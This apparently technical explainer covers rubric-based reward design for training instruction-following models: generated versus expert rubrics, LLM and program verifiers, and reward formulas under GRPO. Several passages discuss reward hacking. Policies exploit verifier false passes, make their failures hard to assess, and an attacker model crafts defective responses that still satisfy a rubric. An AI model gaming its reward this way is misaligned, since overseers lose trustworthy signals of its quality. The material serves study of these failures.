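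Some of the gains may reflect longer answers. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the model trained with human rubrics scored 28.0% and the one trained with o3-mini rubrics scored 28.2%, the same as the model before training. The model trained with online additions kept a smaller lead, at 30.4%. Since those additions started from human rubrics, the result shows that a model can extend expert-written rubrics but leaves open whether it could replace them.

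### The gap on RubricBench

The largest measured difference between human and generated rubrics comes from an experiment that tested judges but did not train a policy. Zhang and colleagues had each model judge RubricBench's 1,147 pairs of responses without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with a human rubric. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better response 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with its own, and 82.5% with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was between 22 and 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

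Letting a model write more rubrics did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two random criteria from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

Two of the benchmark's cases show what the models missed. In one, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query for use in MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric requires the response to state that covering every case is unrealistic, while the generated rubric requires particular software libraries and penalises the honest response. In the other, a user asks what 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the generated rubric rewards correct arithmetic with an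 invented rate of 3%.

Five generation methods produced between 26% and 54% of the criteria in the human rubrics, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated had no match there. Zhang and colleagues call the second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh. Their annotators kept only essential criteria, mostly four to six per rubric, so a method that generates 15 will have many unmatched criteria, some of which may be reasonable. Two rubrics with different criteria can also rank responses in the same order. *Rubricon* (2026) therefore scores the same responses with generated and expert rubrics and correlates the rankings.

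The gap between model-written and human rubrics is likely to be smaller in ordinary instruction following. The benchmark is weighted towards pairs in which the worse response looks better because it is longer, neater or more confident, and several judges without rubrics did worse than chance. The gap was much narrower on the pairs labelled as instruction following, which make up about 9% of the total. With the *OpenRubrics* method, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2% on these pairs using its own rubrics and 85.5% using human ones, compared with 25.3% and 91.3% on the safety pairs. A model can copy an explicit 200-word limit into a criterion, but it has to infer that the right response to a dangerous request is a refusal.

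### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for gaps in a generated rubric by trying to write a bad response that satisfies it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) automates this. A model writes a first rubric from the prompt. A second call to the same model, the attacker, writes a response meant to meet every criterion while containing a serious defect. If the verifier gives that response full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers its quality, a repair step rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

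An attacker could satisfy the song rubric with twelve invented titles. The list would be family-friendly and the right length, with no Beatles songs or repeats, but it would be useless. A repaired rubric would also require the songs to exist. In an example from the paper, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the name of the capital.

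The team tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of response pairs. Scoring with them picked the preferred response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria. The attacker has to write an actual response. When it only described possible defects, accuracy reached just 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets it was lower than with the first drafts.

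Repair helped some stronger generators less. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with checkable answers, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% for GLM-5.1. A strong model can often solve these questions and write the answer into the rubric, so the high starting score partly measures problem-solving.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the first-draft rubrics, 31.9% with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. These gains are useful, but they don't directly show that the policies cheated less. The attacker also tries only a few responses per prompt, and errors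 by the judge that confirms defects can introduce bad criteria.

### Weighing expert against generated rubrics

Only some of this research compares human and generated rubrics directly, and the answer depends on the test.

| Test | Human rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better response on RubricBench (Gemini 3 Pro) | 82.5% | 60.4% |
| HealthBench score of a trained policy | 34.8% | 35.9% with reference answers, 32.0% without |
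| AlpacaEval win rate of a trained policy | 46.4% | 39.5% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 28.0% | 28.2% |

Human rubrics outperform model-generated ones by a wide margin on RubricBench, but the results for trained policies are mixed. One likely reason is that RubricBench uses pairs chosen to mislead a judge, whereas GRPO compares several attempts by the same policy. The trained policies in the table are also small, and their mistakes may be obvious enough to detect with an ordinary rubric. A stronger policy would probably need more careful criteria.

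A reward's accuracy at picking the better response is a weak guide to how well it trains a policy. In tests by Viswanathan and colleagues, the preference model Skywork picked correctly on 89.9% of a set of difficult chat pairs, compared with 80.7% for checklists. But the policy trained with checklists met every constraint on 75.3% of FollowBench prompts, compared with 69.5% for the policy trained with Skywork. The RubricBench gap therefore doesn't imply a gap of similar size in trained policies.

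For requests that state their requirements explicitly, a good generator that has seen some responses can probably write adequate training rubrics. Expert time seems better spent on requests with unstated or impossible requirements, where generated rubrics fail most clearly, and on the rubrics used for testing. If the same generator writes both the training and test rubrics, it is likely to miss the same requirements in both. A policy could then fail to meet those requirements and still improve its test score.

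## Building and testing the verifier

A rubric produces a reward only when a verifier applies it to a response, and some criteria are much harder to apply than others. The hiking request from He and colleagues asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest by average time. Each hike needs a header with the trail name in bold, italics and underlining, then one to three brief paragraphs, then the time in the form "Xhrs Xmins". The response must also replace two trails from the previous answer. The rubric has seven criteria, and a developer has to choose how to check them.

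### A program or a language model

A short program could check most of the seven. It can count the sections, match the times against a pattern, test whether they are in order and search for the names of the two unwanted trails. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text. But it depends on a predictable layout. If a response gives one time as "half a day", the program correctly fails it on format but can't check whether the hikes are in order. It also can't check whether a paragraph describes the hike.

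A language model can attempt all seven, but it may do badly on the ones better suited to a program. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 yes-or-no verdicts about instruction following, nearly two-thirds of them from AdvancedIF. GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of criteria about tone, but only 68.7% of those about quantities and 61.3% of those about order. The weakness varies by model, however, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right on 94.7% of the criteria about order.

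Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, divide the work by type of constraint. Programs check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, checks everything else. The team first tried this on pairs of responses in which one followed the instructions better. When the worse response broke only constraints that a program could check, programs alone picked the better one 60.6% of the time and QwQ alone 31.5%. When it broke only constraints of meaning or style, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. The hybrid roughly matched the better method on each kind. (Scores this far below half suggest that the team counted ties as errors.)

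The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each kind of verifier. They measured the strict task pass rate on IFEval and the share of instructions followed completely on CFBench, a broader benchmark of constraints.

| Verifier used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4% | 63% |
| Programs only | 74.7% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7% | 70% |
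| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 72% |

The hybrid did best, but it beat QwQ alone by only two or three points because about 78% of the constraints in the training data need a language model to check them. With programs alone, the CFBench score fell below its starting point.

With thousands of prompts, another language model has to write the checking programs. Peng and colleagues inspected their generated checkers by hand and found almost no errors. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sampled checkers for about 1,000 constraints by hand, regenerated them when accuracy fell below 95%, and measured a final accuracy of 96.3%. Their prompts average about four such constraints each, so if errors are independent, roughly one prompt in seven has at least one faulty checker. A faulty checker is worse than one that makes random errors, because it repeats the same mistake on every response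 and training can't average it out.

### One call or many

A developer can give the verifying language model its criteria one at a time or all together. RIFL's verifier receives the conversation, the response and the whole rubric in one prompt, then returns an answer to each question and an overall verdict. VerIF also uses a single call per response, to save money. It scores 16 responses to each of 32 prompts at every training step, which takes 512 calls. Checking each criterion separately would take about 2,500 calls.

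Pan and colleagues measured how much the single call reduces accuracy. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Random guessing gives 50%, as does passing every criterion.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole rubric, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
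| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call gained between 7 and 12 points over judging the whole rubric in one call, but the way the team built the benchmark favours separate calls. Four models first judged whole rubrics in a single call, and the team kept only the criteria on which they disagreed. The team then labelled the easier part of the benchmark using the same models' unanimous verdicts on one criterion at a time.

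A fairer comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found almost no difference in accuracy between judging the whole rubric in one call and judging each criterion in a separate call. It tested three inexpensive models on 5,003 human-labeled cases covering student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Using one call raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the gains for Luna and Gemini came from a single set of essays. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because output made up most of the bill and the models write something about each criterion either way.

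Whether a verifier can check several criteria in one call seems to depend on the length of the text being judged. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced RuVerBench, which has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on long outputs. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one call made little difference to accuracy. On coding-agent records averaging 49,400 tokens, every model they tried lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. A single call is therefore reasonable for a list of hikes, but a long conversation with scattered instructions probably justifies separate calls.

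### Reasoning before the verdict

In the table from Pan and colleagues, reasoning before the verdict adds between 7 and 9 points, however the criteria are presented. This may be because some criteria take several steps to check. To judge whether eight hikes run from shortest to longest, as in the hiking rubric, a model has to find eight times and compare them, which is easier if it writes them down first. The reasoning has to come before the verdict because a language model writes in order, so a later explanation can't improve the verdict.

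Reasoning can also matter more than size. On the response pairs from VerIF, QwQ-32B chose correctly 37.4% of the time when it checked everything itself, compared with 28.6% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large but doesn't reason at length. But reasoning takes time. With QwQ running on eight H800 processors, scoring one batch took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of each training step.

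More reasoning helps only up to a point. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort from the default to high, its cost about doubled, but their main findings stayed the same.

### Choosing an off-the-shelf verifier

The best general-purpose models now verify concrete criteria about as well as individual human annotators. On RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on coding records. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which the team settled by reviewing disagreements.

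Smaller models can come close to larger ones on shorter texts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on the reports but only 71.6% on the longer coding records. Size alone is a poor guide, because the older Llama 3.1 8B is similar in size but scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing.

Strong models still make two kinds of mistake as judges. They sometimes accept partial compliance, such as a bold header where the user wanted bold, italics and underlining. In a case adapted from the benchmark, an assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. It refuses to reveal a key but cites the rule as its reason. The judge passes it for refusing, although the criterion is whether it kept its instructions hidden. Judges also add requirements the criterion doesn't include, for instance by failing a hike description because it omits the trail's difficulty.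 GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and more permissive on research reports, so a developer can't assume that a verifier will be equally strict on new material.

A decision model is a much cheaper option. It returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Jev judged all 5,003 cases for about six cents, while the three language models cost between $1.84 and $20.59. On chemistry answers with yes-or-no criteria, Jev was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the language models. However, without written explanations, it is harder for developers to find out why a criterion keeps failing.

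Having a decision model handle the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model saved money but hardly improved accuracy, because the two made the same mistakes. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. In RuVerBench, by contrast, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. The difference probably lies in the criteria. RuVerBench removed subjective and ambiguous ones, whereas most of Rao and Callison-Burch's cases used graded scales, where models may share an interpretation that human raters don't. A second verifier is therefore more likely to help with objective criteria, such as those for a trail's header, than with subjective ones, such as those for a dragon's tone of voice.

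### How RIFL trained its verifier

He et al. instead trained their own verifier, starting from Llama 4 Maverick. For each model response, annotators went through every criterion in its rubric and wrote a reason followed by a verdict. For the hiking response, the expert answered no on the bold-only headers and yes on the other six criteria, giving a short reason each time, such as that the response had two paragraphs per hike.

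In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the verifier learned to reproduce these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. The verifier wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the expert's. If it wrongly passed the hiking headers but got everything else right, its reward was 6/7. If these rubrics were about as long as those in AdvancedIF, the two stages together used more than 140,000 expert verdicts.

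The team tested the verifier on expert labels held out from training. The version of the paper published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, reports agreement with those labels at two levels. At the prompt level, a prompt counts as correct only when the verifier gets every criterion right. This score is a macro F1, which averages the F1 for the two possible outcomes and so gives the rarer one equal weight. The criterion-level scores treat each verdict separately.

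| Verifier | Prompt-level macro F1 | Criterion-level accuracy | F1 on failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.515 | 0.846 | 0.506 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.656 | 0.836 | 0.535 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 | 0.848 | 0.591 |
| o3-mini | 0.706 | 0.864 | 0.633 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.740 | 0.876 | 0.685 |

Training improved the verifier's prompt-level performance from poor to slightly better than that of o3-mini, the OpenAI model that serves as AdvancedIF's judge. It hardly changed the verifier's accuracy at the criterion level, where the verifier still trails o3-mini on both measures. The team's case for fine-tuning therefore depends on the prompt-level score and the verifier's ability to spot failures.

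Training can also produce a verifier that needs less compute. VerIF trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 of QwQ's evaluations. The smaller model ran on one processor instead of QwQ's eight and scored a batch in 120 seconds, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for the policy trained with QwQ.

### From agreement scores to errors

The criterion-level figures show how many failures each verifier caught. Let C be the number of failures it correctly caught per 100 verdicts, M the number it missed, and W the number of met criteria it wrongly rejected. Precision on failures is C/(C + W) and recall is C/(C + M), so F1 simplifies to:

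$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + M + W}$$

M + W is the total number of errors, which is 100 minus the accuracy in percent. Solving for C gives, for the untrained and trained verifiers:

$$C_{\text{before}} = \frac{0.506 \times 15.4}{2 \times 0.494} \approx 7.9 \qquad C_{\text{after}} = \frac{0.591 \times 15.2}{2 \times 0.409} \approx 11.0$$

Training made the verifier stricter but not much more accurate. It caught about 11 failures in every 100 verdicts, up from about 8. The total number of errors barely fell, so wrong rejections also rose by about 3 per 100 verdicts.

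The same formula gives 13.5 caught failures per 100 criteria for Gemini 3 Pro, so at least that many criteria truly failed. The total is at most about 23, because the untrained verifier caught 7.9 failures and can't have missed more than 15.4, its total number of errors. A verifier that passed every criterion would therefore be right between 77% and 87% of the time, so an accuracy of 85% is unimpressive. A developer who looked only at accuracy could choose a verifier that rarely catches a failure.

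Even at 85%, errors accumulate across a rubric. With eight criteria, about the AdvancedIF average, and independent errors, the chance that every verdict is right is:

$$0.85^8 \approx 0.27$$

Real errors probably cluster on confusing responses, which would raise this figure. Clustering might also explain how RIFL's verifier beats o3-mini on whole prompts while making more errors on single criteria.

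### Why missed failures matter most in training

Suppose that 18 criteria in every 100 fail, near the middle of the possible range. The untrained verifier then misses 56% of failures and wrongly rejects 6% of met criteria. The trained one misses 39% and wrongly rejects 10%. With eight criteria, independent errors and an all-or-nothing reward, the chances of earning the reward are:

| Response | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
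|---|---|---|
| Meets all eight criteria | 59% | 43% |
| Fails exactly one | 35% | 19% |

The trained verifier more often fails to reward responses that deserve it. But if half of the policy's responses deserve a reward, about 70% of the responses the verifier rewards are deserving, compared with 63% before training.

Training also tends to make false passes more common and false rejections rarer. If a verifier keeps accepting bold text as a header, the policy gets full reward for it and writes more of it. If the verifier keeps rejecting an acceptable header style, the policy switches to another style that passes. This wastes effort and may narrow the policy's writing, but the response can still do what the user asked. Mehta and colleagues similarly warn that reinforcement learning is efficient at finding and exploiting noise in a reward.

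Under GRPO, a single missed failure can strongly reinforce a flawed response. If four responses each break one instruction and the verifier wrongly passes one of them, that response receives an advantage of about 1.73, the same as a perfect response would have received in its place. However, a stricter verifier that rejects all four gives the policy nothing to learn from.

### Measuring reliability

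Raw agreement flatters a verifier when most criteria are met. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software for rubric judging that borrows better measures from educational testing. The main one is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If an expert and a verifier each pass 80% of criteria, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For criteria with graded levels, Autorubric uses a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement of three levels much more than a disagreement of one.

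Autorubric computes kappa for each criterion separately, so a developer can find the unreliable ones. It can also send each criterion to several judges and report how often they agree. On rubrics for research questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of criteria that called for critical analysis, and about half as often on criteria about lists or depth. Disagreement between judges can reveal a vague criterion, but agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, since judges can make the same mistake.

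The software also includes several common remedies, but none of them worked reliably. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. On 80 synthetic chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by 2.7 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.1 points. A majority vote across three different models was 57.1% accurate, compared with 60.4% for the best of them alone, presumably because the two weaker models could outvote it. These were single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. The choice of model mattered much more, as accuracy ranged from 19.4% for Llama to 60.4% for Gemini.

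Autorubric also lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the developer decides whether to skip that criterion or count it as failed. Skipping is risky in training because a policy could raise its score by making its failures hard to assess.

### A test procedure for a new verifier

A developer can test a verifier before training in five steps:

1. **Label real responses.** Collect responses from the policy, have two experts label every criterion independently, and settle their disagreements. The RuVerBench team spent about 500 hours on its 2,458 labels, or 12 minutes each. The set needs plenty of failures. Estimating a miss rate of about 30% to within five points takes roughly 320 of them, which means about 1,800 verdicts if 18% of criteria fail.
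2. **Separate the errors.** Report missed failures and wrong rejections as two rates, for each type of criterion, and compare them with a verifier that passes everything. An overall figure can hide a serious gap. In one Autorubric test, Gemini 3 Flash classified response length correctly 81% of the time but caught only 14% of the overlong responses.
3. **Run the flip test.** Apply it to some of the labelled responses. For the hikes, add the missing italics and underlining, or swap two sections so that the times are out of order, and check that the verdict changes.
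4. **Repeat the runs.** Send the same responses through the verifier several times and count the verdicts that change. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 71 of 82 verdicts in Rao and Callison-Burch's spot check. If verdicts vary, a majority of three to five votes captures most of the available gain on RuVerBench. Voting can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time.
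5. **Test again after any change.** A provider's update can make a verifier stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of the models it used to grade essays and found a shift in severity in all five comparisons, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The policy changes too, so the developer should label a fresh sample of its responses during training.

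## Combining the verdicts into one reward

A verifier returns a verdict on each criterion, but GRPO needs one number for each response. The hiking response from He and colleagues passed six criteria and failed one. Depending on the formula that combines these verdicts, its reward is 0.86, 0.43 or 0. The choice of formula affects what the policy learns even if the criteria and the verifier stay the same.

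### The main formulas

Suppose a rubric has d criteria, and let v_i be 1 if the verifier passes criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. The fractional reward is the share of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward multiplies the verdicts, so a single failure makes it zero. The hybrid reward is the average of the two:

$$R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i \qquad R_{\text{hyb}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{all}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{frac}}$$

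RIFL uses the all-or-nothing reward, and He and colleagues tested the other two for comparison.

A developer who considers some criteria more important can give each one a weight w_i:

$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by label, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, missing the essential one lowers the maximum reward by 34%, and missing the optional one lowers it by 10%.

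Mehta and colleagues use a formula with separate terms for required, bonus and penalty criteria:

$$R = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} v_c \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} v_c \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1 - v_c)$$

In Mehta and colleagues' formula, the bonus term, weighted by α, adds reward for meeting "Extra Credit" criteria, and the penalty term, weighted by β, subtracts reward for making the mistakes listed under "Dodged Bullet" criteria. Suppose a response meets six of eight required criteria and one of two bonus criteria, and makes the one mistake on the penalty list. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.5, its reward is 0.75 + 0.1 − 0.5, or 0.35. When they trained on ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues set both α and β to zero, which leaves the plain fractional reward.

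These formulas all combine separate verdicts. In holistic scoring, a language model instead reads the response and the whole rubric and returns one rating. Gunjal and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and holistic scoring gave their strongest results overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

### One group under three rewards

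Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt with eight criteria, and they meet 8, 7, 6 and 3 of them. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| Criteria met | Fractional: reward | Fractional: advantage | All-or-nothing: reward | All-or-nothing: advantage | Hybrid: reward | Hybrid: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | +1.07 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.65 |
| 7 | 0.88 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.44 | −0.21 |
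| 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −1.60 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.19 | −1.03 |

Training with the fractional reward makes the response with one failure more likely. The all-or-nothing reward makes it less likely, by exactly as much as the response with five failures. The hybrid reward also makes only the perfect response more likely, but it reduces the likelihood of the worst response the most.

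Now suppose the best response meets only seven criteria, so the group scores 7, 7, 6 and 3. Every all-or-nothing reward is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The fractional advantages are +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68. The hybrid advantages are the same because, without a perfect response, each hybrid reward is half the fractional one, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of one half. The hybrid therefore behaves like a fractional reward until the policy produces its first perfect response.

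*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) and *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describe the all-or-nothing reward as sparse and the fractional reward as ambiguous. Two responses that each meet six of eight criteria get the same fractional reward even if they fail completely different ones, so the reward doesn't indicate to the policy which criteria either one failed.

A reward given only for meeting every criterion quickly becomes sparser as rubrics grow. If a policy meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it writes a perfect response to 43% of prompts with eight criteria but only 12% of those with 20. At 80% per criterion and 20 criteria, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts.

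### What the comparisons found

He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with each of the three rewards and measured the task pass rate on AdvancedIF.

| Reward | Complex single requests | Carried context | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
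| Hybrid | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

The hybrid row contains an error. Its three category scores average 52.8%, not the printed 55.7%, and weighting them by the number of prompts gives about the same result. The printed average equals the score in the first column, so it may be a copying mistake, but one of the category scores could also be wrong. If the category scores are right, the hybrid reward did slightly worse than the fractional one, but the error leaves their order uncertain.

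The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but the fractional reward was 8 points better on carried context, the largest category. On complex single requests, training with the fractional reward left the model almost 11 points worse than before, which is hard to explain by a lack of strictness alone. If every prompt counts equally, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 4.5 points to about 2. He and colleagues say their main results come from single runs, and this comparison presumably does too.

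They offer two explanations for the all-or-nothing reward's lead. The first is that it pushes the policy to satisfy the whole rubric, which is also what AdvancedIF scores. The second is that errors on individual criteria may add noise to a fractional reward. The second is less obvious, because with eight criteria, one wrong verdict changes a fractional reward by only an eighth but can switch an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. But their verifier did compare better with other models on whole prompts than on single criteria, which supports the second explanation.

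*Rubrics to Tokens* repeats the comparison on three small models with different training data and a different verifier. The differences in the AdvancedIF task pass rate are small:

| Policy | Fractional | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 35.3% |

For all three models, the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards produced criterion pass rates within about 0.3 points of each other, even though the fractional reward directly rewards that measure. The rewards differed most clearly in stability. Partway through the fractional run on Llama 3.2 3B, the share of criteria its responses met fell sharply and the policy moved rapidly away from its starting point. That run finished at 68.2% on IFEval, below the untrained model's 70.6%, while the all-or-nothing run reached 76.2%.

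### The case for partial credit

Mehta and colleagues argue for the fractional reward because their rubrics are long. A response that meets 28 of 30 criteria is much better than one that meets 15, but an all-or-nothing reward gives both zero. They did not train a policy with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison, but a rough calculation supports their argument. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter policy met 57.9% of criteria on prompts with a median of 19 criteria. If it met each criterion independently, it would meet all 19 about once in 32,000 attempts. Real failures cluster, so the true rate must be higher, but an all-or-nothing reward would still have given every response zero in nearly every group.

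Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, already met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts. Groups of its responses to similarly difficult prompts would often contain both successes and failures, and an all-or-nothing reward is most informative for such mixed groups. The two teams' choices are therefore compatible, and a developer can decide between them by measuring how often the policy's groups include a perfect response.

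Partial credit has a less obvious cost, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse mathematically. In their simplest model, each possible response y has a score that the policy converts into a probability π(y), and training changes the score at this rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{score}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

Here r(y) is the reward for the response and r̄ is the average reward. A mediocre response that the policy writes often can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it writes rarely. Suppose a prompt has two criteria, and the policy writes the same half-right response 40% of the time, a perfect one 2% of the time, and otherwise fails both criteria. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.22. The half-right response gains at a rate of 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.22) = 0.112, about seven times as fast as the perfect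 one, which gains at 0.02 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.016. With an all-or-nothing reward, the half-right response scores zero and only the perfect response gains.

Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall on mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all had the same two IFBench constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 per constraint could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. But sometimes partial credit quickly taught both constraints despite a large initial difference in difficulty, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. Initial pass rates are therefore a useful warning sign, but they aren't enough to choose between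 the two rewards.

### Making partial credit more informative

Some developers have tried to keep the frequent feedback of partial credit without its drawbacks. *Planner-R1* (2025), which trains planning agents, starts with credit for each constraint, moves to credit for completing whole categories of constraints, and finishes with an all-or-nothing reward. This suits a policy that can't yet produce a perfect response but should learn to.

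*Replay Failures as Successes* removes the constraints that a response missed from the prompt. If a response meets six of eight constraints, the method rewrites the instruction without the other two, so the same response now meets every constraint. The policy gets a success to learn from, but it learns nothing from this example about the two removed constraints.

*ScopeIF* (2026) gives credit for near misses. An invitation with six exclamation points comes closer to a limit of five than one with ten, but an ordinary verdict fails both equally. *ScopeIF* scores each violated constraint by how badly the response missed it. If the response fully meets m of d constraints and the average score on the others is g, the reward is:

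$$R = \frac{m + g}{d}, \qquad 0 \le g < 1$$

Partial credit for near misses therefore never adds up to the credit for meeting one more constraint. A response that meets six of eight constraints scores at least 0.75 but less than 0.875, however close it comes on the other two. Closeness is easy to measure for counts and lengths, but harder for a requirement such as sounding like a friendly dragon.

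*Rubrics to Tokens* deals with ambiguity by identifying which words are responsible for each verdict. A separate small model estimates how relevant each token (a word or part of a word) is to each constraint. If a response uses the forbidden word "ride", the method attributes the failure to the tokens around that word. It multiplies each token's relevance by +1 for a constraint met or −1 for one failed, standardises the results within the response, and averages them over the constraints. It then adds half of this average to the usual GRPO advantage. Combined with a fractional reward, the method raised the AdvancedIF task pass rate by 1.3 to 2.8 points over the fractional reward alone and kept the Llama run stable. It used 8.5% more training compute. It should help most with local mistakes, because a failure in something like overall tone can't be traced to a few words.

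### When equal weights don't count equally

A verifier can also return a degree of confidence instead of yes or no. One common score is the log-probability it gives to "yes" minus the one it gives to "no". This separates responses that would otherwise tie, but a criterion on which the verifier is very confident can then count for more than the rest.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score on responses that meet it and on responses that don't. A verifier might be more confident about word count, with a gain of 30, than about tone or clarity, with gains of 10 each. A response that meets only the word count would then outrank one that meets only the other two criteria, even though all three have equal weight. With Mistral-7B as verifier, the gain averaged about 22 and typically varied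 by about 9 between criteria.

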